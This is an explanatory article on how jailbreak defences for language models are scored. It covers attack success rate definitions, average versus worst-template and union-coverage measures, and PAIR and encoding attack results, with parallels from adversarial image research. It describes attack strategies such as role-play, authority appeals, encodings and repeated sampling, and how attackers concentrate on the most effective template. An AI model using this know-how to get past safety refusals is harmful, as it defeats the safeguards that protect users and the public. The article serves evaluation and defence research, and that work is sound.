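# Jailbreak defences and the wording of attack templates: average and worst-case attack success

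## What is an attack template, and what does an attack success rate count?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as a request for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one of those requests anyway. In many jailbreaks, the attacker leaves the harmful request almost unchanged and adds other text around it, perhaps a story in which the model plays a character without rules, or a claim that the person asking has official permission. If the attacker can reuse that text with other requests, it is an attack template.

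A defence is anything meant to stop jailbreaks. It is usually scored by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that get through, which is normally averaged over many templates. But an attacker who finds the template that works best can use it for every request, so a defence with a low average ASR may still fail often against that template. Whether a published ASR would reveal this weakness depends on what the test consisted of and what the testers counted.

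### The parts of a test

A jailbreak test needs a list of harmful requests, a list of templates, a model with its defence switched on, and a judge. The judge is a person, a set of rules or another model that decides whether a response gave the attacker the forbidden content. The test also needs an attempt budget, the number of responses the attack may draw for one request before the testers count the attack as a failure.

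Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write most of this as J(L(τ(P)); P). A request P goes through a transformation τ (here, the template), the target system L responds, and the judge J returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. P appears again because the judge compares the response with the original request. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *SoK*, that the disguised version would be a poor basis for comparison because the disguise can change the text so much that its intent is hard to match.

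With one response per combination, the results fit in a grid. The one below is invented.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Template's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A (role-play) | success | success | failure | failure | 50% |
| Template B (appeal to authority) | failure | failure | success | failure | 25% |
| Template C (encoded text) | failure | failure | failure | failure | 0% |

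A careful tester also sends the harmful requests without a template. Models sometimes answer undisguised requests, and without this baseline a reader would attribute every unsafe response to the templates. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, made this comparison with 264 requests and eight open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. On average, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% were unsafe under attack.

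The requests in the columns also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. A model that answers this breaks no sensible policy, so counting the answer as a successful attack gives no information about the defence.

### Requests or attempts

Three of the twelve cells in the grid are successes. If we count attempts, the ASR is 3/12, or 25%. If we count requests, the ASR for the same responses is 3/4, or 75%, because three of the four requests got an answer through at least one template.

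Both ways of counting are in use. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR as the percentage of test cases that elicit the harmful behaviour, where a test case is one finished prompt. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides by the number of harmful requests in its dataset, which is 342. The two definitions give the same rate when each request gets exactly one prompt and one response, but they can differ when a request gets several tries. If every request gets the same number of tries, the rate per request (a version of what is later called union coverage) is at least as high as the rate per test case.

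The unit counted as an attempt can differ between rows of the same table. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and states that the denominators are attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.8, using six fixed disguises (such as encodings and role-play) gave 46,956 attempts, six per request, of which 80 (0.17%) succeeded. In tree search, an attacking model grows and prunes a set of candidate prompts. The denominator for that row is 7,826 because an entire search on one request counts as one attempt, however many prompts it took.

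If the 80 successes all fell on different requests, the fixed disguises got through on 1.0% of requests, about six times the printed 0.17%. Tree search reached 8.5%, so the order of the two rows would stay the same. The sixfold difference would matter much more to someone comparing the 0.17% with a figure from another paper.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a case where the way successes are counted probably affects the conclusion. An earlier paper reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first attack varied the model's sampling settings and drew 392 responses per request, and it counted as a success if at least one response worked. The second added an optimised string of characters to each request and drew a single response.

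Repeated tries greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If each response to a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%.

They then sent 160 requests with no template to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% against the same model with about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

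[That last clause is a drafting slip; it should read: "but they are close enough to suggest that the elaborate method added little to plain repetition."]

### Strategy, template and wording

The rows of the grid can vary at three levels. A template family is a strategy, such as role-play. A template is one text that uses the strategy, and a family may hold hundreds of them. An attacker can also change the wording within a template, swapping synonyms or reordering sentences while keeping the same strategy. Xu and colleagues sort attack methods by how many variants each produces for a single request, from fewer than ten to more than a hundred.

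Tables that look like per-template breakdowns often report results only by template family. Franco's row for fixed disguises pools all six, so it doesn't show whether one of them produced all 80 successes. That matters little here, because even that one disguise would have worked on only 1.0% of requests. A pooled row with a higher rate could hide a template that works much more often.

Maple and colleagues sort attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and publish success rates by category. They tried several configurations of each attack on about 15 spare requests and kept the ones with the highest success rates, so the results exclude the weaker variants. They withhold the specific attacks because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train against the test. Both reasons are good, but withholding the attacks means outsiders can't look for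 a single bad template.

Rewording a jailbreak doesn't always help the attacker. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that, among other checks, compares each incoming prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. Its developers took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had a model substitute synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the prompts no longer resembled the stored ones. The success rate fell from 4.9% to 1.4%. The developers suggest that the substitutions also weakened whatever made the prompts work. But the rewriting was meant only to lower similarity, and an attacker who kept the rewrites that succeeded might do better.

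### What the defences react to

Refusal training adjusts the model itself, using examples of requests it should refuse. If those examples use only a few templates, the model may learn to recognise the templates and fail to refuse the same request in a different one.

Filters are separate from the model. An input filter screens the prompt, and what it catches can depend on the prompt's wording if its rules or training examples come from known attacks. An output filter screens the response, which partly avoids this problem, but a template that changes the form of the answer also changes the text the filter has to recognise.

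A protective system prompt is a set of safety instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Instructions that describe particular tricks may do little against others. Xu and colleagues add defences that intervene while the model generates its answer, for example by steering it towards safer words.

The MLCommons results contain a hint of this dependence. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when given the bare requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may be refusing because the prompt looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. They also list genuine robustness, judging errors and failure to understand the disguised prompt as possible causes, and their data don't show which explanation is correct.

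Attack templates are easy to confuse with other things called "templates". A chat template is the fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and it is part of the model's normal operation. The instruction that tells a language-model filter what to look for is part of the defence. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) uses "templates" to mean the system prompts in PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another.

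### From shared prompts to shared benchmarks

People wrote early jailbreak templates by hand and shared them online. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tested the most popular template from one sharing site. It worked on Vicuna, an open chatbot, but failed on all 100 of their requests against Llama 2 and two GPT models. They thought OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was so popular. Its 0% success rate on those models is therefore weak evidence about how other templates would do.

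As research moved to automated attacks, each group tended to build its own test. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, and showed that changing only the permitted response length could change ASR by up to 30%. They built HarmBench, which has 510 harmful behaviours, and first used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench, released the same year, standardised the chat templates, system prompts and judge, and published the attack prompts so that others could rerun them.

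Shared tests removed some of the confusion, but the critiques of 2026 argue that much of it remains. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) can mislead even when every setting matches, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. Xu and colleagues object to relying on ASR alone because it leaves out whether an attack works consistently from run to run. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeated requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

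## How can a low average hide a template that almost always works?

Suppose the testers trust their judge and draw one response for every combination of template and request. They usually want to publish the results as one number, typically the average rate, which is the mean of the templates' success rates with each template counted equally. This is the expected success rate of an unusual attacker who picks a template at random every time.

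### The attacker behind the average

Let aᵢ be the success rate of template i, and let qᵢ be the chance that an attacker chooses that template. For a request drawn at random from the list, the attacker's chance of success is

Σ qᵢaᵢ = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + …

with one term per template and the q's adding up to 1. With M templates, setting every qᵢ to 1/M gives the average rate. So the average is the success rate of someone who rolls a fair M-sided die before each attempt and learns nothing from the results.

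Real attackers learn which templates work. One who discovers that the seventh template works can use it every time, which sets q₇ to 1 and makes the sum equal to a₇. A weighted mean never exceeds its largest value, so no choice of weights can make the sum larger than the largest aᵢ. An attacker who sticks to one template can therefore achieve at most this value, which is the worst-template rate.

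The same two quantities appear in older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for models that face several kinds of attack, uses the weighted sum when the defender knows how often the attacker chooses each attack, and offers the maximum over attacks as an alternative. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) suggests that worst-case measures may be more realistic where security is critical, because an attacker would probably keep exploiting any weakness. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines both an average over a chosen distribution of attacks and the impact of the worst fixed attack.

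### Two defences, one invented test

The rest of this section uses an invented example. Testers try each of 20 templates on 100 requests, so each defence faces 2,000 attempts. Against defence A, 19 templates succeed on 1 request each, and the other, template X, succeeds on 90. Against defence B, every template succeeds on 8 requests.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 2,000 attempts | 109 | 160 |
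| Average rate | 5.45% | 8% |
| Median template's rate | 1% | 8% |
| Worst-template rate | 90% | 8% |

An attacker who uses template X gets A to answer 90 of the 100 requests and B to answer only 8. Yet A looks about a third safer than B by average attack success, and its advantage is even larger by the median, because A does better on the other 19 templates.

A slight preference for X is enough to reverse the ranking. If the attacker chooses X with probability q and spreads the other choices evenly, the success rate against A is 1% + q × 89%. Against B it is always 8%. The two rates are equal when q is 7/89, or about 7.9%, compared with 5% under random choice. An attacker who uses X once in every twelve attempts therefore succeeds more often against A than against B.

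An attacker who has X in a collection of 20 templates and can recognise a useful answer can also find it with little effort. Trying every template once on a single request takes 20 attempts. X has a 90% chance of working, and the other 19 together produce 0.19 successes on average. The testers ran the same search when they filled in their grid, but averaging the results hid X's high success rate.

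Publishing the rates for several attacks doesn't fully solve this if nobody points out the highest one. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library for testing models against adversarial examples, warns about tables that list many attacks but omit the maximum. Readers can conclude that a defence is good because it performs well against several attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) objects to reporting that one defence is stronger against one attack and its rival stronger against another. It calls such results "not useful", especially when one of the attacks is weak. In the invented test, "A wins on 19 templates and B wins on one" would be accurate, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about the danger of choosing A.

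### What a low average rules out

The average puts some limit on the worst template's success rate. If M templates have an average rate of m, their rates add up to M × m. No rate can be negative, so no single rate can exceed that sum. No rate can exceed 1 either, so the worst template's rate is at most the smaller of 1 and M × m.

With 20 templates and an average of 5%, M × m is 100%, so one template may succeed every time while the other 19 always fail. The average alone guarantees that no template reaches 50% only if it is below 2.5% with 20 templates, or below 0.5% with 100. For any given average, a longer list of templates leaves more room for one template that succeeds often, even though the longer list looks more thorough.

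The bound can still be useful when the average is tiny and the list is short. For example, Franco's pooled rate for six fixed disguises was 0.17%, so no single disguise could have had a rate above about 1%.

An average also limits how many templates can have a high success rate. At most M × m divided by t templates can have a rate of t or more. Defence A's rates add up to 109%, so a reader who knew only its average and the number of templates could conclude that at most two templates reach 50%, but couldn't tell whether two, one or none do.

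### Padding and duplicates

The average changes when testers change the list of templates, even if the defence stays the same. If they add 20 templates that never work against defence A, there are still 109 successes, but now out of 4,000 attempts. The average falls from 5.45% to 2.7%, although template X still works on 90 of the 100 requests.

This dilution needn't be deliberate. Testers may keep old templates that developers blocked long ago, or they may include results for requests sent with no template. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows the second effect in real data. When a language model judged the responses, the mean success rate over eight attacks was 26.8%, and it fell to 24.7% when the undisguised requests were counted as a ninth attack. The paper recommends that any reported average state which cases it includes.

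A reader who knows the number of templates can partly undo the dilution by multiplying that number by the average success rate. The product, M × m, is the sum of the rates, and adding templates that never work doesn't change it. For example, 20 × 5.45% and 40 × 2.725% are both 109%. The bound on the worst template's success rate is therefore the same before and after the padding.

Duplicates can also raise the average. If the testers instead add 19 light rewordings of X, each of which also works 90% of the time, the average for defence A becomes 46.6%. Defence A's average can therefore be 2.7%, 5.45% or 46.6%, depending on which other templates are in the list.

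Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, studied this problem for machine-learning tests in general. If two hundred tasks look different but test the same skill, an equal-weight average counts that skill two hundred times. They proposed Nash averaging, a method from game theory in which one player picks the best mix of systems and an opponent picks the hardest mix of tasks. The opponent's mix sets the task weights. Adding a copy of a task doesn't change the scores, because the copies share the original's weight.

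Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari game environments. With the opponent's weights, the human tied with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had appeared to beat humans because the benchmark included too many games that suited the programs. Those games raised the programs' average score, just as the useless templates lower the average attack success against defence A.

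If defence A were the only one in the test, the opponent would put all the weight on template X and the score would be 90%. With several defences, the weights depend on which ones the testers include, which Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also point out that the method doesn't let users choose the weights, though users may have good reasons to prefer different ones. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that overlapping tests are now a problem for language models too, because the models have to handle a wide variety of prompts.

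### Pooling the attempts

Another way to get a single number is to divide total successes by total attempts. This pooled rate weights each template by its share of the attempts, so it equals the equal-weight average when every template has the same number of attempts.

Suppose that template X is long and expensive to run, so the testers try it on only 20 requests and each of the others on 100. X succeeds 18 times, and the others succeed 19 times in total. The pooled rate is 37 out of 1,920, or 1.9%, while the equal-weight average is still 5.45%.

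Testers who notice that X works might do the reverse and run it five times on every request. If it still succeeds 90% of the time, it adds 450 successes in 500 attempts, and the pooled rate rises to 19.5%. The equal-weight average is again 5.45%. The testers' schedule has changed the pooled rate by a factor of ten, though it has nothing to do with how attackers choose templates.

Both calculations are correct, but if a paper reports an ASR of 1.9% without the number of attempts per template, readers can't convert one figure into the other.

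### Measuring concentration

Even without the full breakdown, a summary figure can show that one template accounts for most of the successful attacks. The simplest is the top template's share of all successes, which is 83% (90/109) for defence A and 5% (8/160) for defence B.

The share is the fraction of successes that would disappear if the developer blocked the worst template completely. For A, blocking template X would remove 83% of the successes in the test and lower the average from 5.45% to 0.95%. For B, blocking one template would only lower the average from 8% to 7.6%. Multiplying the share by M × m gives the worst-template rate, which for A is 0.826 × 20 × 5.45% = 90%.

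The second measure, the effective number of templates, takes every template into account. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each template's share of the successes. The result is M if all M templates contribute equally, and 1 if one template accounts for every success. Economists use the same sum to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, and political scientists use its inverse to count the parties that matter in a parliament.

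For defence A, the shares are 90/109 for template X and 1/109 for each of the others. The squares of the shares add up to about 0.683, so the effective number of templates is about 1.5 out of 20. For defence B, each share is 1/20 and the effective number is 20.

These measures hold up better than the average when the list contains useless templates, but they have their own weaknesses:

| Test of defence A | Reported average | Top template's share | Effective number |
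|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 templates | 5.45% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 20 useless templates added | 2.7% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 19 rewordings of X added | 46.6% | 5% | 20.4 |
| X tried only 20 times, attempts pooled | 1.9% | 49% | 4.0 |

Useless templates have a share of zero, so adding them changes neither measure. Rewordings of X are more troublesome, because they split its successes among 20 rows and make the problem look widespread. Grouping rewordings before computing the shares would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which templates count as the same. The last row is easier to fix, because computing the shares from success rates stops the number of attempts from affecting them.

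Neither measure reflects how high the rates are. If one template worked on a single request and the rest never worked, the effective number would be 1 and the top share 100%, but the worst-template rate would be 1%. A defence that failed 90% of the time against every template would have an effective number of 20, the same as defence B. Both measures need to be reported with an average or a worst-template rate.

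*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes a related figure, the Variant Sensitivity Measure, which is the highest success rate minus the mean, divided by the highest. It is 0.94 for defence A and 0 for defence B. It was 0.80 for 36 settings of one real attack on the open-weight model Mistral-7B, where the highest success rate was 81% and the mean was 15.9%.

Unlike the top share, this measure changes when useless templates are added. The 20 useless templates would raise it from 0.94 to 0.97 for defence A. In the Mistral test, 15 of the 36 settings never worked, and without them the measure would have been about 0.66.

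### When the average is informative

The average is a good guide when the templates' success rates are nearly equal. If every template succeeds between 7% and 9% of the time, any weighted average also falls in that range, and the attacker's choice of template hardly matters. For Defence B, the 8% average is the success rate for every attacker limited to one of these templates per request. But readers can't tell from the average alone that the rates are nearly equal. They also need the worst-template rate or the full breakdown.

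An average is also informative when its weights match how often people use each template. For example, a company estimating how many harmful answers its chatbot gives in a month should give rare templates little weight. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing success rates for different kinds of harm makes sense if the test requests reflect what users actually send. For attacks with many settings, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* recommends reporting the mean "under an explicit variant distribution", which means stating the weights.

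Weights taken from real use can go out of date quickly, because attackers respond to what works. If template X appeared in 0.5% of the jailbreak attempts in the company's logs, with the rest spread evenly over the other 19 templates, defence A's weighted rate would be 1.4%. If X then spread online until half of all attempts used it, the rate would rise to 45.5%, with no change to the model or the templates.

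## What can "worst case" mean?

An attacker who uses one template and tries each request once can't do better than the worst-template rate. But an attacker whose template fails can switch to another or send the same prompt again. The worst case therefore depends on what the attacker is allowed to do after a failure, and there are four reasonable ways to measure it.

### Four candidates

The worst-template rate is the success rate of an attacker who has found the most effective template, uses it for every request and takes one response each time.

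A high quantile across templates is less strict. The 90th percentile, for example, is the success rate that nine out of ten templates stay at or below. It prevents one unusual template from deciding the figure, which is a drawback when that template is the dangerous one. In the invented test, defence A's 90th percentile is 1%, because template X is only one of 20. Ineffective templates can also lower a quantile, as they do the average.

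Union coverage is the share of requests that the model answers under at least one of the tested templates. This corresponds to an attacker who tries every template on every request and keeps any useful answer.

Success within K attempts is the share of requests for which at least one of K responses succeeds, where K is the attempt budget. The attacker can use the K attempts on different templates, on repeats of one template, or on the bare request. If each of M templates gets exactly one attempt, K equals M and the figure equals union coverage. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know how the testers used the attempts.

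Metric names are little help in telling these meanings apart. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the definitions in published work and found two uses of "Top-1" ASR. A large comparison of jailbreak methods used it, somewhat vaguely, for the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, which is a form of success within K attempts. The paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, a program that generates attack templates, used it for the success rate of the single best template, which is the worst-template rate.

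### How the figures are ordered

Two of the four figures always fall in the same order, and counting is enough to prove it. Suppose a test has n requests and M templates, with one response for each combination. Let Sᵢ be the set of requests that are answered when template i is used. The template's success rate, aᵢ, is the size of Sᵢ divided by n. Union coverage, U, is the number of requests that appear in at least one of these sets, divided by n.

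The union contains every Sᵢ, including the largest one, so U is at least as high as the highest aᵢ. For the upper limit, add up the sizes of all the sets. This counts every request in the union at least once, and it counts a request several times if several templates work on it. U is therefore at most the sum of the rates, and since it is a share of the requests, it can't exceed 1 either. Together:

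worst-template rate ≤ U ≤ the smaller of 1 and a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M

Union coverage equals the worst-template rate if the most successful template works on every request that any other template works on. It equals the sum of the templates' rates if no two templates work on the same request. The second case occurred in the small grid with three templates and four requests, where the rates were 50%, 25% and 0% and three of the four requests (75%) got an answer.

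Union coverage can't exceed the sum of the templates' success rates, which is M × m, so it has the same upper limit as the worst template's success rate. With 20 templates and an average success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries all of them gets answers to at most 20% of the requests.

For the two invented defences, these limits leave a lot open:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 5.45% | 8% |
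| 90th percentile | 1% | 8% |
| Worst-template rate | 90% | 8% |
| Union coverage | between 90% and 100% | between 8% and 100% |

Each template succeeds on 8 requests against defence B. If they are always the same 8, an attacker gains nothing by trying more than one template. But the 160 successes could also be spread across all 100 requests. In that case an attacker who tries all 20 templates on each request gets everything from B, and may get only 90% from A. B would then be safer than A by worst-template rate but less safe by union coverage.

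Settling this requires knowing which requests each template succeeded on. The testers can get that from the full grid without further tests, but a reader can't get it from each template's success rate alone.

A quantile never exceeds the worst-template rate, so it comes lower in the order. Success within K attempts has no fixed place in the order because it depends on how the attempts are divided among templates. Suppose one template always works on the first of two requests and never on the second, and another template does the reverse. Trying either template twice on each request gets one request answered, while trying each template once gets both answered. If instead the first template has a 50% chance of working on each try and the second never works, two tries with the first succeed on 75% of requests on average, and one try with each succeeds on 50%.

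Adding a template to the grid can't lower the worst-template rate or union coverage, so testers can't hide a bad result by adding more templates. But a longer list can raise both measures, as can a larger attempt budget. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about the figures in their comparison, which generally grow with the number of options. Two defences are comparable on these measures only if they were tested with the same templates and the same budget.

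### Earlier versions in image classification

Researchers who study adversarial examples had much of this argument between 2018 and 2020. Most of them worked on image classifiers, where an attack is a procedure for finding a small change to a picture that fools the classifier. These attacks correspond roughly to templates, and the pictures to requests.

*New CleverHans Feature*, the note that criticised tables without a maximum, also argues that the maximum isn't enough. In its example, each of n attacks fools the classifier on a different one of n pictures. The classifier's error rate under each attack is 1/n, so with 100 attacks the maximum is 1%. But an attacker who picks the right attack for each picture succeeds every time. The note recommends "attack bundling", taking the best attack for each picture and then averaging over the pictures. When the attacks are templates and the pictures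 are requests, this gives union coverage.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave formulas for the two approaches. They considered several kinds of change to a picture, such as faint noise or a slight rotation. Their average risk is the mean of the error rates for each kind. Their "max" risk is the error rate against an adversary who chooses the worst change of any kind for each picture. They found the average useful for studying trade-offs, because training a model to resist one kind of change can make it weaker against another, but they considered the max risk more natural for security.

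They also showed that an adversary can sometimes do more damage than the second measure indicates by blending two kinds of change in one picture. For some pairs of noise types, a linear classifier that resists each type separately also resists the blends. But they proved that blending noise with rotations and shifts can be stronger than using only one or the other. Jailbreakers can combine disguises too, and may get an answer that no template in the test would have produced alone.

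The per-picture measure became routine with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted a picture as broken if at least one of the four fooled the classifier. They tested 49 models with deterministic defences, which always give the same output for the same input. For all but one model, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defended models.

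RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each model, which allows for attacks outside the four. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that a fixed set of attacks is a practical substitute for the true worst case, relevant only to the extent that those attacks would find a failure if one existed. Random testing does not solve this problem. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, as in an example from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

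In practice, the union added little to the strongest single attack. In Croce and Hein's main results for deterministic defences, the strongest of the four attacks was never more than 2.2 percentage points short of the union. For defences that include randomness, the largest difference was 3.8 points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends the per-picture figure, but notes that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it.

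The choice of attack mattered far more than combining the attacks. One of the four attacks left a defended model with 89.5% accuracy, while two others reduced its accuracy to zero. Testers who used only the first attack would have thought the defence excellent. Running all four avoided the risk of relying on a weak attack, even though the model's accuracy against the union of all four was barely lower than against the strongest one alone.

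Research on fairness and reliability uses a related measure, worst-group accuracy, which involves no attacker. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They grouped the pictures by type of bird and background, which gave four groups. Most waterbirds appeared over water, so the classifier could do well by relying on the background. Its accuracy on new pictures was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

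They defined the worst case as the least favourable mixture of the groups and noted that this always equals the worst single group. Similarly, no random mix of templates beats the best single template. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the counterpart of the worst-template rate. Union coverage has no counterpart here, because each picture belongs to only one group, whereas an attacker can try a request with every template.

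Worst-group accuracy also depends on what each group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group. One method that had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data then dropped by about 34.7%. The worst attack success rate among template families has the same weakness, because each family's rate depends on which templates the testers chose to represent it.

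### A large gap on two small language models

The 2026 paper *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measured the difference between the best single setting and union coverage for jailbreaks, and found it much larger than in the image research. Its first experiment used PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, with three system prompts that steer the attacking model towards role-play, logical appeal or endorsement by an authority. The paper calls these system prompts "templates", but they are closer to template families, because the attacking model writes a new prompt for each request.

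The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, drawn from its seven harm categories in proportion to their size. They ran each of the three PAIR templates for one, two and three rounds of rewriting, which gave nine configurations. The targets were two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B, and the HarmBench classifier judged the responses. The last row of the table, which isn't from the paper, gives the union that would result if the three templates succeeded independently.

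| | Mistral, 1 round | Mistral, 2 rounds | Mistral, 3 rounds | Qwen, 1 round | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Authority | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| Union of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |
| Union if independent | 48.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% | 67.7% | 91.9% | 96.5% |

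The most successful configuration was the authority template with three rounds, which succeeded on 69% of requests against Mistral and 75% against Qwen. At least one of the nine configurations succeeded on 88% of requests against Mistral and 93% against Qwen. Counting only the three-round runs of the three templates gives the same percentages, so the shorter runs did not succeed on any additional requests.

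The paper's second experiment, the test of 36 settings mentioned earlier, used an attack that encodes the request. On Mistral, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, while at least one of the 36 succeeded on 100%. The corresponding figures were 52% and 85% for Qwen, and 17% and 43% for a third model, Llama-3.1-8B. Across both experiments, union coverage exceeded the best setting's success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points.

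The paper concludes that researchers should publish the success rate of every configuration they ran, along with the best rate, the mean, the union coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure. The best rate correctly describes the strongest single configuration, but it leaves out requests that succeed only with other configurations. This is the paper's answer to the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. The extra reporting takes little work if the researchers have already run those configurations.

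The recommendation is sound as accounting, but the paper's interpretation of its results needs more care.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure, the gap between the highest and mean success rates as a share of the highest, was 0.425 for PAIR on Mistral and 0.312 on Qwen. The mean covers all nine configurations, so it mixes the effect of the template with the effect of extra rounds. For the three templates at three rounds alone, the measure is (69 − 59) / 69, or 0.145, for Mistral and 0.11 for Qwen. Most of the variation came from the number of rounds, and much less from the template.

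### Different templates or more tries?

The paper explains the large unions by saying that the templates work on different requests and so complement each other. But an attacker who uses three templates also gets three tries, and extra tries raise the success rate even if the templates are interchangeable.

The last row of the table helps distinguish these explanations. With one round on Mistral, the three templates fail on 81%, 83% and 76% of requests. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 51.1% of requests, so the union would be 48.9%, compared with the observed 48%. With three rounds, independence would give a union of 93.4%, compared with the observed 88%.

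In all six columns, the union was slightly lower than it would have been if the templates had succeeded independently. It would have been higher if each template had worked mainly where the others failed. Successes overlapped more in the encoding experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where the union was 43% but would have been about 64% if successes were independent.

The unions are no higher than three unrelated sets of successes would produce, so they aren't evidence of specialisation by themselves. The templates could still be specialised. Some requests are probably easier for every template, which makes successes overlap, and specialisation could partly offset that overlap.

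To see what would be evidence, let pᵢⱼ be the chance that template i gets request j answered in one try. Three figures then follow:

- The worst-template rate is the highest average of pᵢⱼ over the requests that any one template achieves.
- The matched rate is the average over requests of the highest pᵢⱼ, for an attacker who knows the best template for each request and tries it once.
- Expected union coverage is the average over requests of 1 − (1 − p₁ⱼ)(1 − p₂ⱼ)…(1 − p_Mⱼ), for an attacker who tries every template once.

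Each figure is at least as high as the one before it. The increase from the first to the second measures specialisation, and the increase from the second to the third measures the benefit of extra tries. If three templates each had a 24% chance of success on each request, the first two figures would both be 24%, but the third, union coverage, would be 56%.

Croce and Hein's method for randomised defences is close to the matched rate. For each picture, they used the attack that did better on average over five runs, so one lucky run didn't count as a full success. This may partly explain why their gaps were much smaller than those for PAIR.

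The published results lack a control that runs one template three times. For one round of the authority template on Mistral, at least one of three runs could succeed on anywhere from 24% of requests, if the same ones succeeded every time, to 56%, if every request had a 24% chance on each run. At least one of the three different templates succeeded on 48% of requests, which is within this range, so the published rates can't show whether using different templates works better than repeating one.

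PAIR sends one prompt per round, so the table allows a rough comparison between two ways of using three prompts: one round with each of the three templates, or up to three rounds with a single template. Against Mistral, one round with each template succeeded on 48% of requests, while the weakest single template reached 53% over three rounds. On Qwen, the three templates together reached 66%, which was more than role-play (61%) or logical appeal (64%) over three rounds but less than authority (75%). Later rounds build on the target's earlier responses, so three rounds with one template are not just repeated attempts. Still, these results give little support to the idea that switching templates is the better use of three prompts.

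Chouldechova and colleagues ran the kind of control that the PAIR experiment lacks, though for a different attack. The study behind the comparison of 392 tries with one had concluded that changing the sampling settings, which control how random the responses are, made Llama 2 13B Chat easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model, but drew 49 responses for each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings.

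The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from almost none to a small chance per response, which adds up to a large chance of at least one success in 49 responses.

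An average success rate of 20% per response can produce very different results over many tries. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, 49 tries will produce at least one success on only those 20. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, practically all of them will succeed at least once in 49 tries. The average success rate over K tries is therefore the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^K across requests, where p is each request's own success rate per try.

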